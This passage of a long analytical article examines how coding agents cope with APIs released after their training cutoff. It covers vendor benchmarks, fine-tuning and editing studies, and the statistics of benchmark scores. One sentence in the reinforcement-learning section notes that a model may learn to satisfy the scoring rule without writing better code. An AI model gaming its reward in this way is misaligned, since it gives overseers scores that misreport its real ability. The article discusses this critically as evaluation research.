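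### What Next.js shipped, and its later results

In March 2026, with version 16.2, Next.js (2026) began to include its full documentation in the package that developers install. The documentation on disk therefore always matches the installed version, which also solves the problem of outdated manuals online. New projects get an AGENTS.md file with a short instruction for agents to read this documentation before writing code, and the path to it. The file does not include the 8 KB index, so Vercel's 100% does not measure what Next.js shipped.

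In version 16.3, the Next.js development server writes the instruction into AGENTS.md whenever it detects a coding agent, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know". The developers withdrew the skills that only supplied knowledge and removed the knowledge base from their MCP server (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data). They kept skills for jobs with many steps, such as moving a project to a new caching system. In a small comparison on such work, they reported scores of 6 out of 7 with the bundled documentation and 7 out of 7 with a skill, and called the results "directional".

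The public leaderboard that Next.js maintains has grown to what appear to be 28 tasks. These are some of its results from autumn 2026:

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (last run in May) | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (last run in April) | 43% | 75% |
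| Kimi K2.5 (last run in April) | 18% | 46% |

Five of the 16 current models solve every task without the documentation, so the suite can no longer measure whether the documentation helps them. However, the leaderboard reports pass@4, so an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts gets credit for a task 94% of the time. Next.js describes the second column as additional tasks that passed with the documentation. If the column only adds successes, it can't show where the documentation hurt performance, as it did for GPT-4o on common cloud operations.

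The older models' scores are probably too low. Next.js counts a task that a model never ran as a failure, and eight superseded models score exactly 75% with AGENTS.md, or 21 of 28 tasks. Next.js probably added seven tasks after it last ran those models. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 21 tasks and solved 12 without documentation and all 21 with it, which is close to Vercel's original result. The newer models' lead would then come partly from the scoring rule.

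### Do agents read the documentation they have?

Supabase found similar behaviour with newer models, so LibEvoBench's unused search tool and Vercel's unused skill may not be peculiar to those experiments. In its tests, agents do realistic jobs, such as repairing a faulty access rule, in containers that run the actual Supabase software. Fixed checks and a judge model score the result, and an agent may retry once after a failure.

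Whether the agents opened a skill depended on how Supabase had described it. They loaded the main Supabase skill in every scenario where it was available, but they loaded a second skill, on good practice with the Postgres database, in only about 10% of sessions. After Supabase rewrote the second skill's description to state more clearly when to use it, they loaded it in 60%. GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read about eight pages of documentation per scenario, while Claude Code read about two. Even with the skills loaded, Claude Code consulted the documentation in fewer than 40% of scenarios.

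Supabase wrote that skills made less difference to the scores than it had expected. In the scenarios on building an application, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 scored 100% without skills. With skills, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 78% to 100%, GPT-5.4 mini from 78% to 89%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 89% to 100%. These percentages fit a set of nine scenarios, which would make each gain one or two scenarios. The agents still had trouble noticing new products. When they had to write secure server functions, they checked users' identities by hand with the older `supabase-js` library instead of using `@supabase/server`, which Supabase had recently released for that purpose.

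*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) measured this preference for hand-written code directly in Ruby on Rails, a web framework. Eight models attempted each of 21 tasks three times in an existing application. Every task could be solved with a particular Rails API, which the description never named. Hidden tests accepted any code that behaved correctly, and the researchers separately recorded whether the model had used the API.

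Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 92%. Models used the intended API in far fewer runs, from 8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 35% for Claude Fable 5. They succeeded in 92% of the runs that used it and 87% of the runs in which they wrote their own solution. This difference doesn't show that using the API causes success, because better models may both use it and succeed more often.

Kryukov and Petrov also gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the test, Rails guides and API documentation. It used the intended API more often, but its success rate barely changed. Letting it reason for longer raised the rate from 73% to about 86%. Rails is a mature framework, and models can usually complete a task another way if they miss the intended API. Documentation would probably matter more for a new service that offers only one way to do something.

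### What the vendors count as correct

Some large gains depend on what the vendor counts as correct. Schmid and McDonald wrote 117 prompts that ask for Python or TypeScript code using Gemini. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 28.2% to 96.6% with a skill that names the current SDK for each language, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. An answer fails only if it uses one of Google's old SDKs, so code that doesn't run can still pass. The test therefore mainly shows that Gemini 3 models follow a direct instruction about which package to use. Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

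A week later, Google added an MCP server that gives agents its current documentation. Nguyen (2026), in *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP and Agent Skills*, reported a pass rate of 96.3% for the server and skill together, with 63% fewer tokens per correct answer. The pass rate is practically the same as with the skill alone, though the two test sets may differ. The token saving is less impressive than it sounds, because a higher pass rate by itself lowers the number of tokens per correct answer. A rise from 28.2% to 96.3% would cut that number by 71% even if each attempt used as many tokens as before. Nguyen doesn't give the baseline, but if it was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28.2%, a 63% fall would mean that each attempt used about a quarter more tokens.

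The *LLM benchmark* from Paddle, a payments company, tests much more than whether a model uses the right SDK. Models write code for ten tasks, such as cancelling a subscription or showing a customer's past bills, with one attempt at each. Text searches and a judge model then check for details that matter to a real business, such as whether the code confirms that the signed-in customer owns the subscription. The benchmark has baseline, skill and MCP modes. Half of the 29 models in the published table score 96% or more, which leaves little room to compare them. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13% on updating subscriptions and at least 88% on eight of the other nine tasks. With only one attempt per task, it is unclear whether the low score reflects a real gap in its knowledge or a bad attempt.

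The latest models also score at or near 100% on the 17 tasks set by Laravel, the maker of a PHP framework, when they have documentation from its tool Boost. Laravel concluded that passing tests had become too weak a standard. It now plans to measure how many tokens an agent needs and whether the code follows the framework's conventions.

### Tuning and commercial interest

Vendors often improve their documentation until models pass a test, then report the improvement on that same test. *Convex Evals*, by Hunt, describes this process at Convex, which sells a database platform. Hunt looked for the categories where models did worst and adjusted Convex's guidelines until the failing cases passed. In one category, four of eight tests kept failing. Hunt found that the models left out the line `"use node";`, which Convex requires in files with certain functions, and misunderstood how Convex stores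 files. He added a rule for each problem, and the models improved on those tests. Convex says that its guidelines increase models' success by about 20%, based on results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

This is a good way to write guidelines, since customers will run into the same errors. But it makes the 20% a poor estimate of the gain on tasks Hunt hadn't looked at. A fair estimate would need tasks that he never used for tuning. Vercel has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it compressed its index from 40 KB to 8 KB and confirmed on the same suite that the agent still passed everything. Supabase avoids part of the problem by keeping known failures in a separate suite that doesn't count towards its published scores.

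NVIDIA ran the largest of these tests, covering more than 300 skills for over 30 of its products. Claude Code and Codex attempted each task with and without the relevant skill, and in August 2026 the average correctness score was 46 out of 100 without skills and 87 with them. NVIDIA's evaluation tool generates each skill's test cases from that skill's own folder, so the questions are likely to cover what the skill explains. NVIDIA also evaluates skills before publishing them, which may keep weak ones out of the average. It made only one attempt per task for 85% of the skills and reported no confidence intervals. The gain ranged from about 2 to 46 points across products, so the average is a poor guide to the gain for any particular product.

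The conflict of interest is most obvious when a vendor tests an aid it sells. Upstash sells Context7, a service that supplies agents with current documentation. In Upstash's *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 50 questions twice, once with Context7 and once from memory alone. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers with the official documentation and ran the code, and a person reviewed its verdicts.

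| Problem | From memory | With Context7 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that failed to run | 13 | 1 |
| Answers that didn't follow current documentation | 50 | 8 |
| Invented APIs, in total | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals | 8 | 0 |

Upstash chose questions about libraries that had changed or appeared after the model's cutoff, and acknowledges that the 50 failures in the second row follow from this choice. The first row is also too favourable to Context7. Two of its other projects failed to run at first, but Upstash didn't count them because the fault lay in how the projects had been set up. More importantly, Upstash barred the baseline from searching the web. That fits the isolated networks Upstash had in mind, but the test doesn't show whether Context7 is better than ordinary search, which is what most developers want to know.

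Upstash reports one case in which the model wrote the old pattern even though its output acknowledged that Context7 had returned the current documentation. This report is more credible because it goes against Upstash's interest. Ashik and colleagues studied the same conflict between documentation and memory in much older models, and it evidently still occurs.

Vendors also use such tests to promote their products over competitors'. InsForge, a Supabase competitor, compares its own platform with Supabase on 30 tasks. Companies that sell coding agents used the earlier Next.js suite in a similar way. Blackbox AI advertised a score of 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own agent as state of the art. Factory listed the same model at 56% in its agent and 42% in Claude Code, and ranked its own agent with GPT-5.2 first at 66%. The agent software affects the score, so a framework's leaderboard doesn't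 measure the model alone.

Claims without a stated method deserve even less weight. AAIF, an industry foundation, reported in its write-up of a 2026 conference talk that Supabase had earlier found "0% security compliance" without tools and 100% success on security-critical tasks with an MCP server and a skill. The write-up does not give the number of tasks. In the broader suite that Supabase later published, agents passed most scenarios without a skill. The models were newer and the tasks different, but the later result is the better guide because others can inspect and run the scenarios.

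Involving outsiders helps too. According to Ruby on Rails (2026), the firm Evil Martians designed the tasks and ran the evaluation for the Rails test. But it did so for the framework's own foundation, and none of these vendor results comes with an independent replication. The nearest academic comparison is *SkillsBench* (2026), which tested seven combinations of agent and model on 86 tasks from 11 fields, many of them unrelated to any vendor's SDK. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, well under half of NVIDIA's gain in correctness. The tasks and scoring are too different to attribute the whole gap to bias, but 16 points is probably a better first guess for the gain from a skill that nobody has tuned to the test.

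## Can a new API be trained into a model after its cutoff?

Further training can teach a small model to use a new API, but usually only if the training includes worked examples, and it often weakens the model's other abilities. Training has been more successful at teaching models to use documentation, though they still need to be given that documentation.

Having the knowledge in the weights would still be useful. *LibEvoBench* points out that an agent may write hundreds of API calls in one file, and that it only looks something up when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. A model that had properly learned `bw_adjust` could use it without having to recognise a gap first.

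### Ways to change what a model knows

A developer can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on text about the new version, such as Seaborn's 0.13.0 documentation or programs that use `bw_adjust`. Many researchers use LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. With either method, the change can affect all of the model's output, so it may get worse at unrelated tasks or lose information about the older version.

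Knowledge editing targets a single fact. The developer supplies a prompt that produces the wrong call, along with the right call. Some methods change the weights in a few layers, while others store the correction in a separate memory and apply it to similar prompts. An edit can be too narrow and work only on the original prompt, or too broad and change calls to other functions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This only strengthens answers that the model already produces sometimes. A model that never uses `bw_adjust` can't be rewarded for it, so in practice the prompt has to mention the new API. The model may also learn to satisfy the scoring rule without writing better code.

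### Invented updates in CodeUpdateArena

Real API changes soon enter the training data of newer models. To test models on changes they haven't seen, *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) uses 161 changes that GPT-4 invented for 54 real Python functions, such as a `reverse` argument for `numpy.argsort`. Models trained after its publication may still have seen these changes.

GPT-4 also wrote code that implements each change, and 670 tasks that call for the changes. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the changed function and fails at least one with the original. The second condition excludes solutions that work without the change. Without seeing the changes, GPT-4 wrote a working solution for 54.1% of the tasks, but only 2.7% of its solutions relied on the change.

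The researchers compared putting the function's new docstring (its built-in documentation) in the prompt with two kinds of LoRA training, handling one update at a time. The first kind trained the model on the docstring. The second trained it on two solved tasks for the update, repeated twice and mixed with two solved tasks for an unrelated update. The researchers then tested each trained model on other tasks for the same update, without the docstring in the prompt. They used HumanEval to measure damage to general coding ability.

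| Model | No update | Docstring in prompt | Trained on docstring | Trained on solved tasks | HumanEval, before and after training on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 4.4% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 22.9% | 39.8% → 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 6.7B | 2.9% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 27.7% | 49.3% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B | 3.2% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 29.4% | 67.1% → 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.7% | 34.1% | – | – | – |
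| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9% | 58.7% | – | – | – |

Training on the docstring taught the models almost nothing they could use and lowered their HumanEval scores by 9 to 11 points. Training on solved tasks worked much better, and for these small models it also worked better than putting the docstring in the prompt.

But that comparison is unequal, because the prompt contained no solved tasks. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much examples help in a prompt, using Python tasks built around APIs outside a given model's knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 43.0% of the tasks when given the API's name and signature, and 67.2% when given usage examples instead. Much of the advantage of training in CodeUpdateArena may therefore have come from the examples themselves rather than from training on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only the docstring, scored twice as high as the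 best of the trained models.

The gain could also come from learning what the benchmark's tasks look like. To check, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 only on solved tasks for other invented updates. In this smaller experiment, its score rose from 2.6% to 9.6%, compared with 34.8% when the training included the right update. So about a fifth of the gain came without training on the right update. (Some differences printed in the paper imply a starting score of 3.6%, which hardly changes this estimate.) With five attempts per task, the model trained on the wrong updates reached 21.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 21.7% with the right docstring in its prompt. The remaining gain is still good evidence that a model can learn a new argument from two examples.

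The damage was severe for two of the three models. After learning a single update, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 lost almost half of its HumanEval score. Even on the benchmark's own tasks, its score fell from 46.8% to 38.7% when any working solution counted. DeepSeek-Coder v1 did not degrade this way, and the researchers don't know why.

### Real updates in CodeSync

Invented changes may differ from the ones that maintainers make. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared function signatures in older and newer versions of six Python libraries for *CodeSync* and found about 6,000 changes. They kept only the 220 APIs (less than 4% of the total) for which they could collect 15 valid calls from GitHub. Anyone who wants to train a model on real uses of a new API will face the same shortage of examples.

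DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each call in both an old and a new form. The researchers tried five training methods on five models, using ten pairs per API for training and five for testing. The table shows the results for DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to prefer the new call to the old one. BLEU measures how closely the model's parameter list matches the reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test.

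| Model | Completion (BLEU) | Multiple choice | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 → 24.5 | 28.5% → 33.4% | 25.5% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.9 → 23.4 | 32.6% → 37.0% | 29.2% → 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 → 24.1 | 29.1% → 36.4% | 51.8% → 40.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.4 → 26.5 | 10.9% → 20.5% | 28.6% → 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.0 → 26.8 | 31.3% → 6.4% | 67.9% → 58.8% |

The completion scores tripled or quadrupled, but no method got any model above 37.9% on the multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-Coder's multiple-choice score fell sharply because the model stopped following the answer format. If the models had learned the new signatures, they should have been better at recognising a correct call among three wrong ones.

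Most likely, the models partly learned the parameters and partly learned what DeepSeek-V3's rewritten calls look like. The training and test calls cover the same 220 APIs and come from the same generator. CodeSync didn't run the code and, unlike CodeUpdateArena, had no control group trained on other APIs. It is therefore weaker evidence of learning, even though its API changes are real.

### Editing deprecated calls

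*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* compares ten editing methods on code that small models reliably complete with a deprecated function, such as `torch.svd` instead of `torch.linalg.svd`. After each edit, the researchers tested the same prompt, a reworded version, different code that needs the same function, and unrelated code, where the model's answer should stay the same. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, scored by whether the completion contains the expected function name:

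| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Different code | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| MEMIT | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI (weights unchanged) | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

MEMIT's designers built it for facts such as who is president of a country, where a few words determine the answer. The code before a function call is much less specific. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls such methods "fundamentally inapplicable" to code, and MEMIT did perform poorly here. GRACE, which uses a separate memory, corrected the prompt it was given but little else. AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, applied the correction to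 different code but also changed half of the model's answers on unrelated code. The researchers' AdaLoRA-L avoids most of this damage by not changing the layers that matter for every API.

ReplaceAPI corrects the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. When a program finds a deprecated name in the output, it cuts the text off there, inserts the new name and lets the model continue. The researchers favour AdaLoRA-L partly because it gets parameters right more often. On the edited prompt, 63.9% of AdaLoRA-L's lines matched the reference exactly, compared with 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. But on different code, the figures were 21.4% and 22.8%, and ReplaceAPI was also ahead for the other two models. AdaLoRA-L's advantage on parameters seems to come from training on the same line it was tested on. Replacing function names wouldn't help with `violinplot`, though, because it kept its name.

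### Training models to use update notes

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, left the new APIs in the prompt and trained models to pay attention to them. Ashik and colleagues later documented how often models fail to follow such notes. For ReCode, GPT-4 wrote old and new versions of programs based on real release notes, and experts reviewed them, which produced about 2,000 examples. During training, the model saw the old program and the update note and had to write the new program. If its answer was valid Python, it received a reward of

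3.5 × similarity − 1.5

where similarity to the reference runs from 0 to 1. Invalid Python scored −2, and the model could gain or lose another point for its answer format.

The researchers then tested the models on a corrected version of CodeUpdateArena, with the update in every prompt. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with DAPO, one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms they tried. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of HumanEval.

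| Model | Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | ReCode with DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeUpdateArena | 67.3% | 69.4% | 78.7% |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 7B | CodeUpdateArena | 59.1% | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| | HumanEval+ | 71.3% | 64.0% | 68.9% |

After ReCode training, the 7B Qwen model outscored the 32B version, which solved 75.7% of the problems without that training. The 7B model can't have memorised the answers, because it trained on migrating code between real versions, while the test asks for new programs that use invented updates. ReCode therefore shows that a model can learn to follow update notes, but not that it can learn an API. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the researchers counted any working solution, including those that ignored the update. However, a general improvement in coding probably doesn't explain the result,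 because HumanEval+ scores fell slightly.

*NovelAPIBench* separates the two kinds of learning more directly. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for 80% of the APIs and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.3% to 2.3% without documentation and from 71.3% to 82.8% with it. RAFT, a form of fine-tuning for models that use retrieved documents, raised the score with documentation to 85.3%. The skill of using documentation clearly carried over to new APIs. The low scores without documentation don't show that fine-tuning can't teach an API, because the training didn't cover the APIs in the test.

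Some of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's rules. A solution must call the intended API to pass, and training reduced the share of answers that did the task without it from 6.9% to 0.3%. That could explain up to 6.6 points of the improvement. The trained models also corrected many errors in the surrounding code, which is harder to attribute to learning the rules.

*Option-GRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to 12 SDKs that it calls "unseen" because the model scored below 25% when tested on its knowledge of them. All 12 came out before the model's cutoff. Success on them would be useful evidence that a model can learn obscure software, but the model may have seen some of it before.

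### Losing the old version

HumanEval scores are weak evidence of whether an updated model can still write `bw` for a project on Seaborn 0.12.2. The check on unrelated code in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* doesn't cover this either, because it excludes both the deprecated function and its replacement. Yet DPO explicitly trains the model against the old call, and unlearning methods have the same aim. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) treats knowledge of deprecated APIs as something to remove. In *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) suppress the old API while promoting its replacement, and report that general coding ability survives. A proper test of what the model has lost would require it to write code for both the old and new versions of the library.

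Training on one library can also weaken knowledge of another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports experiments that trained small models on the API of cyclopts, a Python library, using a version released after their training cutoff. When the training text listed each signature three times, the models memorised the text, but a model with 4 billion parameters could name the parameter at a given position only 2.7% of the time. On an easier test, which required rating the right parameter name above several alternatives, models of three sizes succeeded in 29% to 38% of cases, up from 14% to 19% before training. On Python's standard library, however, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 25.0% to 17.9%.

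### Costs compared with documentation in the prompt

Each edit takes little computing time. AdaLoRA-L took 3.8 seconds per edit on a consumer graphics card. CodeSync counted 4,260 changed signatures between PyTorch 2.0.0 and 2.5.0, so one edit for each would take about four and a half hours. It is unclear whether a model would still work properly after thousands of edits, given what a single update did to DeepSeek-Coder v1.5. Collecting examples and checking for damage take more work than the edits themselves, and the whole process must be repeated for every model and every release.

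Documentation adds tokens to every request that includes it. If a function's documentation takes 1,000 tokens and a million requests need it, the model processes a billion extra tokens. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), which is about documents in general, gives these extra tokens and the risk of retrieval errors as reasons to train documents into a model. The risk of retrieval errors clearly applies to APIs. In *NovelAPIBench*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.4% of tasks when it got the right documentation directly, but 51.0% when software had to retrieve it. The number of extra tokens is easier to reduce, since the model solved 69.5% with just usage examples and a signature.

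Training could also come to require less compute. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) presents a second network that reads a document and produces the additional weights in less than a second. But training that network takes a lot of compute, and each new language model needs its own network. Researchers would also have to show that a model can write working code from what it absorbs, which models trained on docstrings failed to do in CodeUpdateArena.

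For a public library, documentation in the prompt is the better choice for now. Maintainers can write it once for all models, including those whose weights they can't access, and keep a separate copy for each version. Training on a specific API makes more sense for a company that runs its own model and constantly uses the same private library. Training a model to follow documentation is more widely useful because the skill still applies after the next release.

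## Do the scores measure coding ability?

Closed-book scores on recent APIs measure coding ability poorly. They depend on programming skill, but also on when the model's developer collected the training data, what the data contained, and how well the model remembers facts it saw only a few times. Scores on the same tasks are a better measure when the model is given the documentation, although many of the tests are too small to rank models with similar scores.

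### Separating skill from knowledge

Memory for rare facts varies a lot between models. GPT-4o and the smallest StarCoder2 model were nine points apart on common AWS and Azure operations, but 27 points apart on rare ones. Larger models tend to remember more and to program better, so a closed-book score can rise with coding ability without being a good measure of it.

An invented example shows how the ranking of two models can depend on the test. Suppose that both attempt tasks on old APIs from memory, and tasks on new APIs with and without documentation:

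| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old APIs, closed-book | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New APIs, closed-book | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| New APIs, with documentation | 75% | 65% | 10 points |

A scores higher than B on APIs that both models had time to learn, and on new APIs when both have the same documentation. B scores higher only in the middle row, so someone who saw only that row would conclude that B is the better programmer. A's 10-point lead with documentation is the best estimate here of the difference in programming skill, or at least in the ability to use an unfamiliar API.

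Without documentation, A scores 40 points lower on new APIs than on old ones, and B scores 10 points lower. If the new tasks are no harder, these drops measure how much not knowing the new APIs lowers each model's score. If they are harder, but equally so for both models, the 30-point difference between the drops still measures how much more this lowers A's score than B's. Documentation raises A's score by 35 points and B's by 5, which leaves each model 5 points below its score on old APIs. That remaining gap could come from trouble reading the documentation, a tendency to keep using old APIs, or harder tasks.

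The example doesn't explain why B knows the new APIs better. B may have a later training cutoff, or it may be better at remembering things it rarely saw in training. Testing both models on obscure APIs from well before either cutoff would help distinguish these explanations, since a later cutoff would give B little advantage there.

Actual results are less clear-cut. In Liang and colleagues' Rust tests, for example, giving models API information did not narrow the gap in scores between older and newer API changes.

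### Comparisons with other coding tests

If closed-book API tests measure general coding ability, models that do well on them should also do well on other coding tests. Misra and colleagues compared scores on GitChameleon 2.0 with scores on two such tests, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real problems that users reported in popular Python projects. In LiveCodeBench, they try to solve programming contest problems. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

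| Correlation of GitChameleon 2.0 with | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.550 | 0.675 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.214 | 0.130 |

This pattern is plausible. Fixing a bug in a real project usually involves its libraries, while a contest problem mostly requires an algorithm.

But correlations across a handful of models can't establish much. Elsewhere in the paper, a correlation of 0.392 across 19 models has a p-value of 0.097, meaning two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in ten. If the comparisons with other benchmarks also covered 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about 0.32 to 0.86 for SWE-bench and from −0.34 to 0.55 for LiveCodeBench. Both intervals include 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderate for both benchmarks. With ten models, the SWE-bench interval would start at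 0.08. Several of the models also belong to the same family, so they provide less evidence than as many unrelated models would.

*DevBench* (Golnari, Kumarappan and colleagues, 2026) scores API use separately from other coding tasks, so the two can be compared. The researchers used records of over a billion code completions to identify six kinds of task that programmers often need help with, including calling library functions correctly. They then had GPT-4o write 1,800 tasks in six programming languages and reviewed them by hand.

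GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% to 84% on DevBench's API tasks, but 48% to 49% closed-book on GitChameleon 2.0. DevBench's tasks may be easier, since they supply the surrounding code and ask for about six lines on average, and GPT-4o probably wrote them around APIs it knew well. Still, these models can evidently use libraries competently, so GitChameleon 2.0's focus on changes between versions probably explains much of their low scores on it.

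### How large is the sampling error?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks its builders could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% on GitChameleon 2.0's 328 problems, this is √(0.25 / 328), or 2.8 percentage points. The true score will be within about two standard errors in 95% of cases. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other tests:

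| Test | Tasks | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RustEvo² | 588 | 2.1 points | 46% to 54% |
| GitChameleon 2.0 | 328 | 2.8 points | 45% to 55% |
| UpdatedAPI | 30 | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% |
| Next.js leaderboard | 28 | 9.4 points | 31% to 69% |

Suppose one model scores 48% on GitChameleon 2.0 and another scores 51%. If we treat the scores as independent, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 3.9 points, so the scores don't show which model is better. A 3-point difference would be clear only with about 2,200 tasks. In the invented example, A's 10-point lead with documentation would be clear on 328 tasks but not on 30.

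Small tests can still detect large effects. Compiler feedback raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on UpdatedAPI by almost 42 points, far more than sampling error could explain. Each model attempted each of the 30 projects twice, but two attempts at one project are less informative than attempts at two different projects. The standard error for a score of 50% is therefore between 6.5 points, the value for 60 separate tasks, and 9.1 points, the value for 30.

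Problems about the same library can be related in a similar way, because a model that knows one part of NumPy probably knows other parts too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related tasks as only partly independent evidence. GitChameleon 2.0 covers 26 libraries, with about 13 problems each. If every library had the same number of problems, and results within a library had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would rise from 2.8 points to about 4. The larger figure is the relevant one for estimating how a model would do on other libraries.

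Comparing two models task by task can reduce the error, because it removes the effect of tasks that are easy or hard for both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for this paired standard error:

SE = √(variance of the differences / n)

For each problem, the difference is 1 if only the first model passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if they get the same result. Misra and colleagues found that most pairs of models agree on a large share of the problems, so this method would reduce the standard error. If the models with 48% and 51% got different results on 15% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points instead of 3.9, which is still too large to separate them. A 3-point lead would be clear only if they got different results on fewer than about 25 of the 328 problems.

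GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.1-nano by 14.7 points closed-book, almost four standard errors. After both models could retry with error messages, GPT-4.1 trailed by 4.3 points, about one standard error. The error messages clearly removed the larger model's lead, but it is uncertain whether the smaller model overtook it.

### Randomness in the answers

A model can also give different answers to the same task. For their main results, Misra and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. They then repeated the test ten times at a temperature of 0.8. For eight of the eleven models, the average was within about 2 points of the original score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 50.0% to 41.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 38.1% to 46.4%.

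At zero temperature, Pro led Flash by 12 points, a gap that Misra and colleagues cite as evidence that model size matters. At a temperature of 0.8, Flash led by more than 5 points. Both runs used the same problems, so a standard error based on the number of problems doesn't account for this difference. It is hard to believe that changing the temperature reversed which model knows more about Python libraries. Perhaps one setting led to more badly formatted answers.

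Published error estimates may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If this applied to GitChameleon 2.0, the correct standard error would be about 5 to 7 points instead of 2.8.

### Dated tests and memorised answers

A model can't have memorised answers about an API that didn't exist when its training data ended. This gives tests on recent APIs an advantage over ordinary coding tests, whose problems and solutions are often online. Once those enter the training data, which is known as contamination, a model may recall a solution instead of working it out.

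*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates its problems for this reason. It contains 612 problems from three contest websites, published between May 2023 and August 2024, each labelled with its contest date. A fair test then uses only problems from after the model's cutoff, or after its release if the developer doesn't state a cutoff. A coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, shortly before the model's release, and GPT-4o's score fell at around its official cutoff in autumn 2023. Each two-month period had only about 40 of these LeetCode problems, so the score for any one period is imprecise, but several models showed similar drops at different dates.

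The LiveCodeBench paper found that some models, mainly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. This suggests that their developers had tuned them, deliberately or not, to problems like those in HumanEval.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, looked for a more direct sign of memorisation by counting how often each problem from the contest site Codeforces and the mathematics site Project Euler appeared on GitHub. Among problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 cutoff, GPT-4 had a higher pass rate on those that appeared more often, even after accounting for difficulty. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 later Project Euler problems, and the researchers found no significant relationship between appearances and pass rate for problems after the cutoff. They also found no significant change in the problems' difficulty or topics at the cutoff,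 though they acknowledge that some other change could have contributed.

Avoiding contamination is a much stronger reason to use recent APIs in open-book tests than in closed-book ones. A contest problem published after the model's training cutoff contains everything needed to solve it, so a good enough programmer could solve it by reasoning alone. But no one can deduce that Seaborn's developers chose the name `bw_adjust`. A closed-book test on a post-cutoff API therefore avoids memorised answers but leaves the model mostly guessing, so a low score is little evidence of poor skill. Including documentation in the prompt makes the task more like a new contest problem, because the model has the facts it needs and must use them in a new way.

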